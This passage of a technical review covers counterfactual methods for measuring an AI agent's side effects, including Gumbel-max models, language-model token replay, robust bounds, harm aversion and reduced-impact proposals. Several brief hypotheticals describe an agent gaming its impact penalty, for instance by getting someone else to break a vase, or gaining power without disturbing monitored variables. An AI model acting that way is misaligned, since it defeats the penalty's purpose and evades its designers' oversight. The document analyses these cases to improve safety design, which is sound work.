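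With more than two outcomes, monotonicity as stated no longer applies, and the choice of model can produce odd results. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. One model divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, giving each a segment as long as its probability. The outcome that occurs is the one whose segment contains $U$. If outcome 2 occurred, $U$ was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action that range belongs to outcome 3, so the model implies that outcome 3 would have happened. Ordering the outcomes 1, 2, 4, 3 gives outcome 4 instead. The switch from 2 to 3 is especially strange because the alternative action doesn't change the probability of outcome 2 and makes outcome 3 less likely.

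They propose a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude such switches. If outcome $i$ occurred, the alternative action can lead to a different outcome $j$ only if it multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. Outcome 2 has a factor of 1, so it cannot switch to outcome 3, whose factor is $0.25/0.3$, or about 0.83, but it can switch to outcome 4, whose factor is 2.5. With two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

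Oberst and Sontag then give a model that always satisfies the condition. The Gumbel-max model draws a separate noise value $g_j$ for each outcome, by taking a uniform random number $u_j$ and computing $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$. The outcome is whichever $j$ has the largest total

$$\log P(j \mid s, a) + g_j.$$

This reproduces the right probabilities for any action. To get a counterfactual, one keeps the noise and changes the probabilities.

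For example, let the noise be 0.2 for "whole" and 2.1 for "broken". If the agent does nothing, the breakage probability is 10%, and the totals are $\log 0.9 + 0.2 \approx 0.09$ and $\log 0.1 + 2.1 \approx -0.20$, so the vase survives. If the agent leaves a rug bunched up, which raises the breakage probability to 20%, the totals become $\log 0.8 + 0.2 \approx -0.02$ and $\log 0.2 + 2.1 \approx 0.49$, and the vase breaks. Under this model, the breakage on this visit therefore counts as an effect of the agent's action.

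When the noise is unknown, one can draw random sets of noise values and keep those that would have produced the observed outcome. Oberst and Sontag also describe a faster method, which draws the winning total first and then draws the others from values below it.

They tried this on a simulator of patients with sepsis. They drew 1,000 patient histories of up to 20 steps under a good treatment policy, and learned transition probabilities from them with blood glucose and diabetes hidden. They then trained a second policy on the learned model. It was worse than the original, but two standard evaluation methods rated it better, and so did the counterfactual method on average. The counterfactual method was useful for examining individual patients. In 10% of the histories, the patient died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy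 would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Holding the noise fixed did not correct the error in the learned probabilities, but it picked out histories in which a reviewer could find it.

Measured quantities such as temperature or blood pressure can be easier to handle. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, use models in which the state, the action and the next state together determine the noise exactly. Suppose a model predicts 20 degrees with the heater on and the thermometer reads 21.3. If noise is added to the prediction, it was 1.3 degrees. If the model predicts 18 degrees without the heater, the only possible counterfactual temperature is therefore 19.3. But if the noise has several dimensions, different models of this kind can fit unlimited data perfectly and still disagree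 about counterfactuals. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez avoid this in their experiments by giving each component of the state its own function and noise term.

### Replaying the sampling noise of a language model

The Gumbel-max model has also been used with language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every possible token, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses Gumbel noise to pick the tokens and reuses the same noise after the text is changed. An evaluator could use this method when a language model plays the visitor, so that the simulated visitor's responses are sampled with the same noise whether or not the agent acts.

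Here the causal model can be known. If the developer samples tokens using Gumbel noise and stores the noise values, the Gumbel model describes how the text was generated. A sampler that assigns each token a segment of an interval and picks a random point would choose tokens with the same probabilities but would give different counterfactuals.

For text that already exists, the noise has to be inferred. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses hindsight Gumbel sampling, which draws noise values under which the model would have produced the observed tokens. Positions after the end of the observed text get fresh noise. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to student writing. It recovers noise that would have produced a student's text, changes the language model's input, and replays the noise. A setting controls how strongly the noise pulls the new text towards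 the original. The counterfactual is about the model, not the student, because the recovered noise describes how the model could have written the student's text.

Noise tied to token positions can also become misaligned, as random draws from a shared seed can in a simulator. If the new text has one extra word near the beginning, every later noise value applies to a different part of the sentence. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* starts from a summary of the agent's action, such as its general type, so two differently worded refusals can count as the same action. The method infers the noise behind that summary, works out what the summary would have been in the changed situation, and chooses an action to fit.

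*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) holds chance events fixed in both the agent and its environment. A user gives a language-model agent an instruction, and the agent acts on an environment and reports back. To estimate what the agent would have reported under a different instruction, the method reuses the Gumbel noise for the agent's tokens and a random seed for the environment. The environment has to be a simulation, possibly a digital twin (a computer model of a particular real system). This partly addresses the doubt that Krakovna and colleagues raised, but the seed represents chance events in the real system only as accurately as the twin does.

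### Bounding the answer over all models

A designer who does not want to pick a causal model can compute the range of answers across all compatible models. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* starts from a general model with one noise value for every rule that assigns a next state to each state and action. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions there are $|\mathcal{S}|^{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}$ such rules, or $10^{40}$ for a world with ten states and four actions. Searching over all the ways to distribute probability among them is infeasible, but the paper proves that the highest and lowest counterfactual probabilities have simple formulas.

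If the observed transition had probability $P_{\text{obs}}$ and an outcome has probability $P$ under the alternative action, then without further assumptions the chance that the alternative would have led to that outcome lies between

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{P-(1-P_{\text{obs}})}{P_{\text{obs}}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\; \frac{P}{P_{\text{obs}}}\right).$$

Suppose the agent crosses the room and the vase breaks, and that the vase has a 10% chance of breaking whether or not the agent crosses. The probability that it would have broken anyway is between 0 and $0.1/0.1 = 1$, so observing the break does not narrow the range. If the vase survives, the probability that it would have broken under inaction is between 0 and $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11. When the outcomes under crossing and inaction differ as often as possible, they differ on all of the 10% of visits where the vase breaks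 and on one ninth of the other 90%, for a total of 0.2, as found above.

Such ranges can be too wide to be useful, especially over many steps, so the paper adds two assumptions, counterfactual stability and what it calls counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, an outcome that occurred cannot be less likely in the counterfactual than it was before the observation, and a possible outcome that did not occur cannot be more likely. Gumbel-max models can violate the second part. In the paper's example, the actual action could have led to states 0, 1 or 2 and led to state 1. The alternative action leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and state 2 with probability 0.6. The Gumbel-max model changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65 after the observation, while the two assumptions together leave them at 0.4 and 0.6. With no assumptions, each could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

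The researchers looked for better actions than those taken rather than measuring the effect of doing nothing, but the formulas are the same. For each of 100 observed paths, they found the policy with the highest guaranteed reward over all compatible models and compared it with the best policy under the Gumbel-max model. The table gives the average width of the probability ranges and the average reward of each policy under the least favourable model.

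| Environment | Width, no assumptions | Width, both assumptions | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, less random | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld, more random | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81.4 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85.4 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37.3 | 2.56 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99.0 | −221 |

The robust policy was bound to score best on this measure because it maximizes it, so the size of the gap is more informative. In the sepsis simulator, relying on one causal model turned a comfortable guarantee into a small loss. The assumptions narrow the ranges only slightly. Computing the ranges was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling Gumbel noise.

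All this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) estimate them from recorded paths, put a confidence interval around each, and compute ranges that hold for every set of probabilities within the intervals. They tested the method on the less random GridWorld, where the policy being evaluated has a true expected reward of 333. The average range was 249 to 387 with exact probabilities, 183 to 398 with probabilities learned from 10,000 paths, and 241 to 389 with a million paths. More data therefore reduces the uncertainty about the probabilities, but not the 138-point width that comes from not knowing the causal model.

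Lally and colleagues also count how many observed actions would have had to change to guarantee a given reward. On one GridWorld path that ended in a fire, changing a single action kept most counterfactual paths out of the fire but took none of them to the goal. Changing two actions took more than 60% of them to the goal. The Gumbel-max model often gave too low a count, so fixes based on that count would fail under other compatible models.

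An impact penalty could use such a range. The cautious choice is to set the penalty at the highest deviation that any model allows, but this again gives the agent a reason to guard the vase. Crossing the room without affecting the visitor's odds incurs a penalty of 0.2, because under some model the crossing changed a fifth of the visits. Crossing and also guarding the vase incurs exactly 0.1. The penalty is lower this time because a certain outcome leaves no doubt about what the agent changed. Using the lowest deviation avoids this problem, but it leaves unpenalized any harm that an equal number of lucky escapes could cancel out.

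Knowing which events the action can affect works better than either extreme. If the agent crosses behind a closed door, its route cannot affect whether the visitor stumbles. If the stumble has its own noise term, then in every remaining model the visitor stumbles in both futures or in neither, and the deviation is 0 without assuming monotonicity. The general model behind the formulas cannot use this information because it has one noise term for the whole state. A programmer supplies the same information by giving each event its own random number.

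### Effects that pass through other people

Holding chance events fixed does not hold other people's choices fixed. Suppose the agent parks in a doorway, and a visitor squeezes past a table instead and breaks a vase. The chance events are the same in both futures, but the visitor's route is different. The comparison attributes the broken vase to the agent, even though the visitor chose the route.

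*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) isolates the part of an effect that runs through other decision-makers. In its example, an AI system recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. The system recommended treatment C, and the patient did badly. Recommending treatment E might have helped because E is better for the patient, or only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. To measure the clinician's part, the paper compares the patient's actual outcome with the outcome in a third, artificial world, where the system's recommendations stay as they were, starting with C, but the clinician acts as they would have after a recommendation of E. Any difference must have come through the clinician.

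Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split the total effect into two parts. They examine a simulated patient whose treatment failed, and estimate that overriding the system at step 10 would have had an 82% chance of success. About 37.4 percentage points of this came through the later decisions of the clinician and the system, and about 44.6 through the patient's condition. The second part is how much would be lost if, in the world with the override, the patient's next state had not changed but everyone's later decisions had. Starting from the actual world and changing only the patient's state gives a different number, and the two parts then need not add up to the total effect, because a decision can matter more for a patient in one condition than in another.

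Both papers rely on a version of monotonicity to get single numbers, so the split between 0.374 and 0.446 depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with data. A designer could still use the method to penalize an agent less for what people freely choose to do in response to it. That would be appropriate when a visitor takes an odd route around a robot, but it would also let an agent get a vase broken for a smaller penalty by persuading somebody else to break it.

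## Whether the particular outcome matters or only the odds

Holding chance events fixed requires a causal model that no experiment can fully confirm. A designer should accept that cost only if it matters what happened to this particular vase, and not just how often vases break. The case for the same-chance comparison is a short argument:

1. A side effect is a change that the agent made in the case at hand. Whether it made one depends on what would have happened in that case without it.
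2. Two policies can produce the same probability of every outcome and still change different cases, as doing nothing and the "swap" policy do.
3. So a measure that uses only the probabilities gives both policies the same score, and misses the side effects of one of them.

Krakovna and colleagues seem to have had something like this in mind in 2020, when they asked for a comparison with one specific counterfactual. A critic can deny that there is any fact about what would have happened to the vase. The first premise would then define side effects in terms of something that doesn't exist. A critic can also accept the conclusion but deny that an agent should care about such side effects when choosing what to do.

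### Counterfactuals in a chancy world

Much of the philosophical discussion starts from David Lewis's account from the 1970s. On this account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in all the nearest possible worlds where A happens. These worlds share our history until shortly before A and obey our laws of nature afterwards.

Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, describe a problem that arises if those laws are chancy. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a ball that someone is holding would have a minute chance of hanging in the air if she let go. A world where that happens shares our history and breaks no law, so it is among the nearest worlds, and "if she had let go, the ball would have fallen" is false. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues on similar grounds that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. It is still true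 that the ball would very probably have fallen.

The example of the room with the vase works without exotic physics, as long as the visitor's 10% chance of breaking the vase is real and doesn't just reflect our ignorance. If the agent smashes the vase, it is false both that the vase would otherwise have survived and that it would otherwise have broken, because either could have happened. We can say only that it would have had a 90% chance of surviving.

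Pitcovski and Peet apply the problem to harm. On the most widely held account, an event harms a person to the extent that she would have been better off without it. Suppose someone dies at 20. In most of the nearest worlds where she lives on, the rest of her life is worth 2, 4 or 6 units to her. In one, a freak quantum event damages her brain and leaves her in constant pain, and the rest of her life is worth −10. The value of her death to her then ranges from a loss of 6 to a gain of 10, so it is not definitely a harm.

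Lewis later revised his account so that worlds containing freak events count as more distant. This rescues the ball, but a 10% stumble is not a freak event. Two other repairs do give definite answers about the vase, though not ones a designer would want:

- Some philosophers hold that one world is simply the nearest, as a brute fact. If that fact has no connection with how the actual visitor walked, this amounts to a separate-run comparison, which penalizes guarding the vase less than leaving it alone.
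- Others count a counterfactual as true if C happens in most of the nearest worlds. The vase would then always have survived. If the agent crosses the room and the visitor happens to knock the vase over, the agent takes the blame, so crossing has an average penalty of 0.1, and crossing and guarding has 0.

Both repairs therefore bring back the reason to guard the vase. Pitcovski and Peet find a related fault in them when the actual world is the unusual one. Suppose you buy a lottery ticket and win, so buying it benefited you. Now imagine you hadn't bought it. In that world, buying a ticket would have lost you money, because most tickets lose. So not buying it would also have benefited you. They conclude that rejecting this account of harm seems the best option, but that no available alternative explains why death is bad for the person who dies.

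### Morgenbesser's coin

An example usually credited to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser suggests instead that the particular outcome matters. Someone offers you a bet on a coin whose toss is truly random. You decline, and the coin lands heads. It seems plainly true that if you had bet on heads, you would have won.

On Lewis's original account, it is false that you would have won if you had bet. The coin landed after you declined, so a world where you bet and it lands tails shares our history up to your decision and breaks no law. The natural diagnosis is that the account ignores the fact that your bet has no influence on the coin, which is why the actual result carries over to the world where you bet. The same goes for the lottery, provided that your purchase doesn't affect the draw. The winning number would have been the same, so not buying the ticket would have been a loss.

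This supports holding the visitor's behaviour fixed, as in the earlier case where the visitor stumbles against the empty table after the agent has smashed the vase. The reasoning uses only the fact that the visitor stumbled and the assumption that the agent didn't influence it, so the stumble need not have been settled in advance.

It doesn't cover every case, however. Suppose the agent locks the front door and the visitor goes home. Nobody walked past the table, so there is no stumble or safe passage to carry over, just as there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. In an example from Pitcovski and Peet, Ruth plans to toss a coin at the next junction. Heads will probably take her to a treasure and tails to a gang of kidnappers, but she dies before she gets there. They accept that there is no fact about whether her death was good or bad for her, and point out that even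 determinism wouldn't supply one, since how the coin landed would depend on exactly how she came to survive.

A penalty that the designer works out in advance can handle the locked door without serious difficulty. Locking the door, like guarding the vase, ensures that the vase survives, so the expected deviation is 0.1 under any causal model. The case is harder if the agent crosses the room and distracts the visitor. The visitor then takes a different walk from the one they would have taken, and the coin example doesn't show which parts of the actual walk to keep. A simulator can still produce an answer, because the programmer has given the visitor's first pass by the table its own random number. That number is a fact about the program, but for a real room the designer would have to stipulate it.

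So the first premise seems right about the smashed vase and the empty table. It is doubtful whenever the agent's action changes or prevents the chance event, which are also the cases where different causal models disagree.

### A different act in a deterministic world

If the world is deterministic, the visitor's stumble follows from earlier events and chance plays no part in it. But *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr, 2016) describes a puzzle that arises only under determinism. The distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything you do, including how often you blinked while reading the last sentence. If you had blinked once more, at least one of them would have had to be different, because together they entail the number of times you actually blinked.

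Lewis thought that if you had blinked, history would have been the same until a moment or so beforehand, when a "small miracle", probably somewhere in your head, would have broken the actual laws of nature and made you blink. Dorr thinks the world would have obeyed the same laws but would always have been slightly different, in ways too small for anyone to notice. Lewis had objected that small differences soon grow into large ones, so such a world might look nothing like ours by now. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, a world that starts close enough to ours will stay as close as one likes for any finite time. The rapid growth of small differences helps his view, because it lets two worlds match closely until shortly before the blink and then diverge.

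A simulator avoids the puzzle of how the agent came to do nothing, because the agent's action is an input. In a structural causal model, as Richens and colleagues describe it, an intervention replaces the rule that normally sets a variable with a fixed value and leaves every other rule alone. Setting the action to "do nothing" cuts the link between what the agent observed and what it did for that one step. This is close to Lewis's small miracle, except that the programmer performs it.

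Setting the action also rules out a misleading reading of the question. Dorr borrows an example of someone at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement. If he had jumped, he would have been killed. But since he isn't suicidal, one can also say that he would have jumped only if there had been a safety net. Philosophers call the second reading "backtracking", because it changes the past to explain the act. The same confusion can arise with a robot that stops only when a person is in its path. Suppose the path was clear and the robot kept moving. On the backtracking reading, if it had stopped, someone would have been standing there. If a designer sets the action to "stop", the path stays clear. An engineer who overrides a real robot by remote control does much the same thing.

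### Equal recovery rates, unequal harm

If there is a fact about what would have happened, it may or may not matter to what an agent should do. Richens and colleagues argue that it does, using the example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate.

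| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Would have died untreated but recover | 30 | 40 |
| Would have recovered untreated but die | 0 | 10 |

Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, and the 10 in the last row are those who would have recovered without treatment, as half of all patients do. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived. No objective based only on recovery rates can express that preference.

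They define the harm of an action $a$ with outcome $y$ as

$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(y^* \mid a, y)\, \max\left(0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\right),$$

where $y^*$ is an outcome the patient might have had under the default action, and $U$ is how good an outcome is for the patient. A harm-averse agent maximizes the expected value of $U - \lambda h$. With $U = 1$ for recovery, $U = 0$ for death and $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$. This has the same form as an impact penalty that counts only losses, except that it requires the patient's utility function, which impact measures are supposed to do without.

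In their second example, Alice has invested $80 and has an expected return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, and it cancels the investment if the penalty's weight is above a fairly small value. An assistant that penalizes harm never lowers Alice's expected return. Richens and colleagues explain that a variance penalty penalizes the assistant for market losses as if it had caused them.

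This is a good argument against penalizing variance, but not against every measure that uses only the odds. A comparison with the distribution under inaction would show that the trade raised every possible return by $10 and did not change the market risk.

A variation on the example tests the disagreement more directly. Suppose the assistant moves Alice's money to another fund with the same mean and standard deviation, whose returns are independent of the first fund's. Her odds stay the same, but the two returns will usually differ. If both are normally distributed, the expected harm is about $56, and so is the expected benefit. At $\lambda = 1$, a harm-averse assistant would refuse to switch unless the new fund's expected return were about $39 higher. Alice can't tell in advance which fund will do better, and it is hard to see why she would want her assistant to turn down an extra $38 in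 expected return.

### The statisticians' objection

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call basing treatment on counterfactual outcomes "dangerously misguided". In their example, a patient has a 49% chance of recovery with treatment and 21% without. They would treat him and everyone like him, because no other rule based on the same information produces more recoveries. The treatment could harm anywhere from 0 to 21% of these patients, but Dawid and Senn see no use for this percentage even when it can be calculated.

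A harm-averse doctor would need to know $h$, the share of patients the treatment harms. If recovery counts as 1, the doctor treats only if $0.28$ exceeds $\lambda h$. At $\lambda = 1$ that is always true. At $\lambda = 2$ it is true only if the treatment harms fewer than 14% of patients, which no trial of this kind can establish. A doctor who assumed the worst would then withhold the treatment, and 28 fewer patients in every 100 would recover.

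Dawid and Senn's most incisive criticism, in their view, is that fewer patients recover whenever concern for counterfactual harm changes the decision. For example, if a new version of treatment 2 cured 85% of patients and killed 15%, it would score $0.85 - 0.075 = 0.775$ at $\lambda = 1$. That is still below treatment 1's 0.8, so a harm-averse doctor would stay with treatment 1 and lose five more patients in every 100.

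Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, make the same point, that "in general, more people will die", although they say they are promoting neither approach. Defenders can answer that a doctor who kills a patient does something worse than one who fails to save a patient, so the two deaths shouldn't count equally. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that no patient ever finds out which kind of case hers was, so nobody could tell from a policy's results how well it had done by this standard. They propose defining harm instead as choosing a treatment with lower expected utility, given what is known about the patient. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) proves that experiments can determine the expected loss only if the loss is a sum of separate terms for each possible outcome, and a penalty for mismatches is not such a sum.

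*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) argues that the two ways of determining harm always agree, so that people on either side would make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. This can't extend to harm aversion because, as Sarvet and Stensrud acknowledge, the decisions can differ when harms and benefits have unequal weights.

How far this objection applies to impact penalties depends on what the agent knows. Dawid and Senn use the probabilities given everything the doctor has observed about the patient. The swap policy requires an agent that can predict stumbles, so the two policies have equal odds of breakage only if the designer ignores what the agent observed. When the agent sees a steady visitor and smashes the vase, it raises the chance of breakage, given what it knows, from 0 to 1. If the designer compares the odds separately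 for visits where the agent does and doesn't foresee a stumble, the average absolute difference is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 1/9 = 0.2$, the same as under the same-chance comparison.

That removes the most troubling example of the second premise. The remaining cases are like Alice's two funds, where even the agent can't tell whom its action will help and whom it will hurt. The statisticians' view is more persuasive in these cases, but less so if a designer wants to know afterwards what the agent broke, because the owner of a broken vase can reasonably ask whether it would otherwise be whole.

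### Russian roulette and snakebites

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, test harm aversion on a case where you have to play Russian roulette with one of two guns. The usual gun has a bullet in one of six chambers and the new one has a bullet in one of seven, so anyone would switch to the new gun.

Suppose the two guns' outcomes are independent. Then in 5 cases out of 42 the new gun kills you and the old one wouldn't have, and in 6 cases out of 42 it is the other way round. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, switching is worth

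$$0.5 \times \frac{6}{42} - \frac{5}{42} = -\frac{1}{21},$$

and you should keep the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil avoid this by working out the chance of survival with each gun before applying the double weight. Switching then raises the chance from 5/6 to 6/7, which is worth $0.5 \times 1/42 = 1/84$.

The perverse answer comes from treating the two outcomes as independent, as a comparison of separate runs does. If a single random number between 0 and 1 determined the outcome with either gun, and you died when it was below 1/6 with one gun or below 1/7 with the other, switching to the safer gun would kill nobody and save one player in 42, which is again worth 1/84. But there is no reason in the story to prefer that pairing. Each gun has its own spin, so there is no common chance event to carry over, as there was with Morgenbesser's coin. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025),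 which develops an account of counterfactuals that doesn't assume determinism, also treats the two outcomes as independent. Since no actual event supports either pairing, a player can decide only by the odds.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the guns with a snakebite. The current antidote fails only for the one person in six who has a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails only for the one in seven who has a different condition. The odds are the same as with the guns, but each patient's genes determine the outcome before anyone chooses, so changing the antidote would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved. They think a preference for the status quo can make sense in this case.

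They also describe an intermediate case, in which a company will lose either all the customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by 6 or all those whose numbers are divisible by 7. The outcome is fixed in advance, but the customers at risk have nothing relevant in common, so it might be reasonable to treat the outcome as chance. So whether a preference about harm applies depends partly on why one holds it, with a visitor who has a bad knee resembling the snakebite patient and one who slips at random resembling the player with the gun.

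### Consistency and circles

Gelman and Mikhaeil also say that preferences about unrealized outcomes violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of classical decision theory. Someone who violates them may accept a series of trades that is certain to lose money. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply that maximizing expected counterfactual utility satisfies all the axioms if an outcome includes both what happened and what would have happened under each alternative. Ordinary decision theory needs a further axiom requiring indifference to what would have happened otherwise.

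They reuse the numbers from the roulette example for a judge who can release someone before trial or demand bail. Five out of six people avoid rearrest if released, and six out of seven do under bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of about 14% of people but causes the rearrest of about 12% who would otherwise have avoided it. A judge who gives more weight to the second group doesn't seem irrational, although the arithmetic is the same as for the guns.

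They also criticize replacing outcomes with probabilities. One can write the rule for the two guns in several ways that agree whenever each outcome is certain. One version takes half the chance of dying with the old gun times the chance of surviving with the new one, and subtracts the chance of the reverse. Putting in the survival probabilities gives −1/21 again. The proposal therefore gives no definite answer until someone chooses a formula.

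Koch and colleagues show that an agent can coherently care about counterfactual outcomes. This result is modest, because the axioms would equally permit an agent to care about the colour of the visitor's coat. They don't help a designer decide whether an agent should care about counterfactual outcomes.

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different consistency problem, using the example of a patient with latent tuberculosis who has three options. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

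| Option | Outcomes and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 (one sixth), 4 (five sixths) |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 (one half), 5 (one half) |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 (five sixths), 6 (one sixth) |

Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for between one half and two thirds of patients, depending on how the outcomes pair up. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for between two thirds and five sixths of patients. A doctor who switches whenever a change helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which do worse than no treatment for most patients. Comparing averages avoids this cycle, because all three options have an average rank of 3.5.

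These cycles arise partly because the rule ignores how much better or worse an outcome is, and partly because the standard of comparison changes with every switch. If the designer scores each option against no treatment throughout, every option gets a single number, so the ranking can't form a cycle. An impact measure whose baseline is inaction since the start avoids cycles for this reason. Stepwise inaction can still produce them, because continuing the current treatment becomes the new default after each switch. Koch and colleagues likewise find that cycles can appear when the comparison depends on which options are available, and they describe another way of ranking outcomes that always avoids them.

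### What people do when they judge counterfactuals

In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues found mixed evidence that people keep chance events as they were, as the intuition about Morgenbesser's coin might suggest they do. They taught 47 students a small causal system of hormones in mice, where hormone A usually causes B, and B and C can each cause D. The students first answered general questions, such as how likely a mouse is to have A if it doesn't have B. Later they saw particular mice and judged how likely each one would have been to have A if it hadn't had B. Someone who redrew all the chance events would give the same answer to both questions.

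For a mouse with all four hormones, most students usually gave higher probabilities than they had given for mice in general, so what had happened to this mouse influenced their answers. To measure this influence, Rehder and colleagues fitted a model that Lucas and Kemp introduced in 2015. It has a "stability" setting, which is 1 for someone who keeps the chance events inferred from the actual case and 0 for someone who draws them afresh. For example, suppose frying bacon sets off a smoke alarm only if there is no strong draught, and the chance of no strong draught is 0.67 in general but 0.91 once the alarm has gone off. A person with a stability of 0.5 would use a value about halfway between the two.

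The median stability was 0.264, much nearer to redrawing than to keeping. Students varied widely. A model that ignores the actual case fitted best for 21% of them, and for about 69% the best fit was either the stability model or a rival in which people start from the actual chance events and redraw some of them. For a visitor who has just stumbled against the table, a stability of 0.264 gives a probability of $0.264 \times 1 + 0.736 \times 0.1$, or about 34%, that the vase would have broken anyway. The same-chance comparison gives 100%, and a fresh draw gives 10%.

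These figures don't show that people reject the reasoning behind Morgenbesser's coin. The students had to imagine *observing* that a hormone was absent, not that someone had removed it, and observing an absence allows backtracking to its causes. An impact measure concerns an action that the designer sets. To test that case, an experiment would need to tell people that the robot stood still and ask whether the visitor would still have stumbled.

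## Comparing whole distributions of futures

A designer who agrees with the statisticians that only the odds matter can compare the probabilities of all possible outcomes with and without the agent, and doesn't need a causal model of each visit. This is easy in the room with the vase, where there are only two outcomes. In a larger world, the designer has to decide which outcomes to list, how to measure the distance between two sets of probabilities, and what "without the agent" means.

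### An AI that might not switch on

Armstrong and Levinstein define "without the agent" as a world where the AI was never switched on. If the AI were certain to be switched on, such a world would have probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it would be undefined. They therefore send the switching-on signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI has little impact on an outcome $A$ if $P(A \mid X)$, the probability of $A$ given that the signal gets through, is close to $P(A \mid \neg X)$, the probability of $A$ given that the gas blocks it. The wire can be almost perfectly reliable, because $P(A \mid \neg X)$ doesn't depend on how likely $\neg X$ is.

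*The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) describes an earlier version, in which a master AI writes the source code for a second AI and sends it over a wire. Noise occasionally erases the code. The master is rewarded for up to a thousand paperclips and penalized for the difference the second AI makes to the world.

Conditioning on $\neg X$ treats the blocked signal as evidence about the world, so the resulting difference may not measure what the AI causes. Suppose the owner of the vase switches a robot on only when a visitor is coming, and the robot then does nothing. The vase breaks on 10% of days with the robot on and on none with it off, because only visitors break it. The difference is 0.1, though the robot caused none of it. If random noise in a wire decides whether the robot starts, much as chance assigns treatment in a randomized trial, a visitor is equally likely either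 way and the difference is 0.

Armstrong and Levinstein lose little by setting causal alternatives aside if the wire is good, but its noise must be unrelated to everything else. If a power cut can both block the signal and leave the visitor stumbling in the dark, the comparison will again count something the robot didn't do as the robot's impact.

They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people cannot see whether it is running. Otherwise, people's reactions would make the two sets of worlds differ whatever the AI did.

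### Grouping worlds by billions of variables

A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running. Every complete world $w$ therefore has probability zero given either $X$ or $\neg X$, so the two distributions don't overlap. To make them comparable, Armstrong and Levinstein use coarse-graining, treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of such variables, so that an AI could hardly gain much power without disturbing some of them.

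Write $V_w$ for the values of all these variables in world $w$, with continuous quantities rounded into bins. The penalty is

$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|.$$

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself. The definitions can also be rough. For example, the stock exchange's numbers could be defined as whatever comes out of a particular cable, even in worlds where the exchange no longer exists. But the designer has to leave out variables too closely tied to the switch. The AI's own electricity use would reveal $X$ immediately, though the whole county's might not.

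The list of variables can't be chosen on physical grounds alone, so somebody has to decide which ones matter to people. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions tilt the Earth's balance slightly and shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. A variable can also serve as a warning sign. Few people care about the Moon for its own sake, but an action that made it disappear would almost certainly affect things they do care about.

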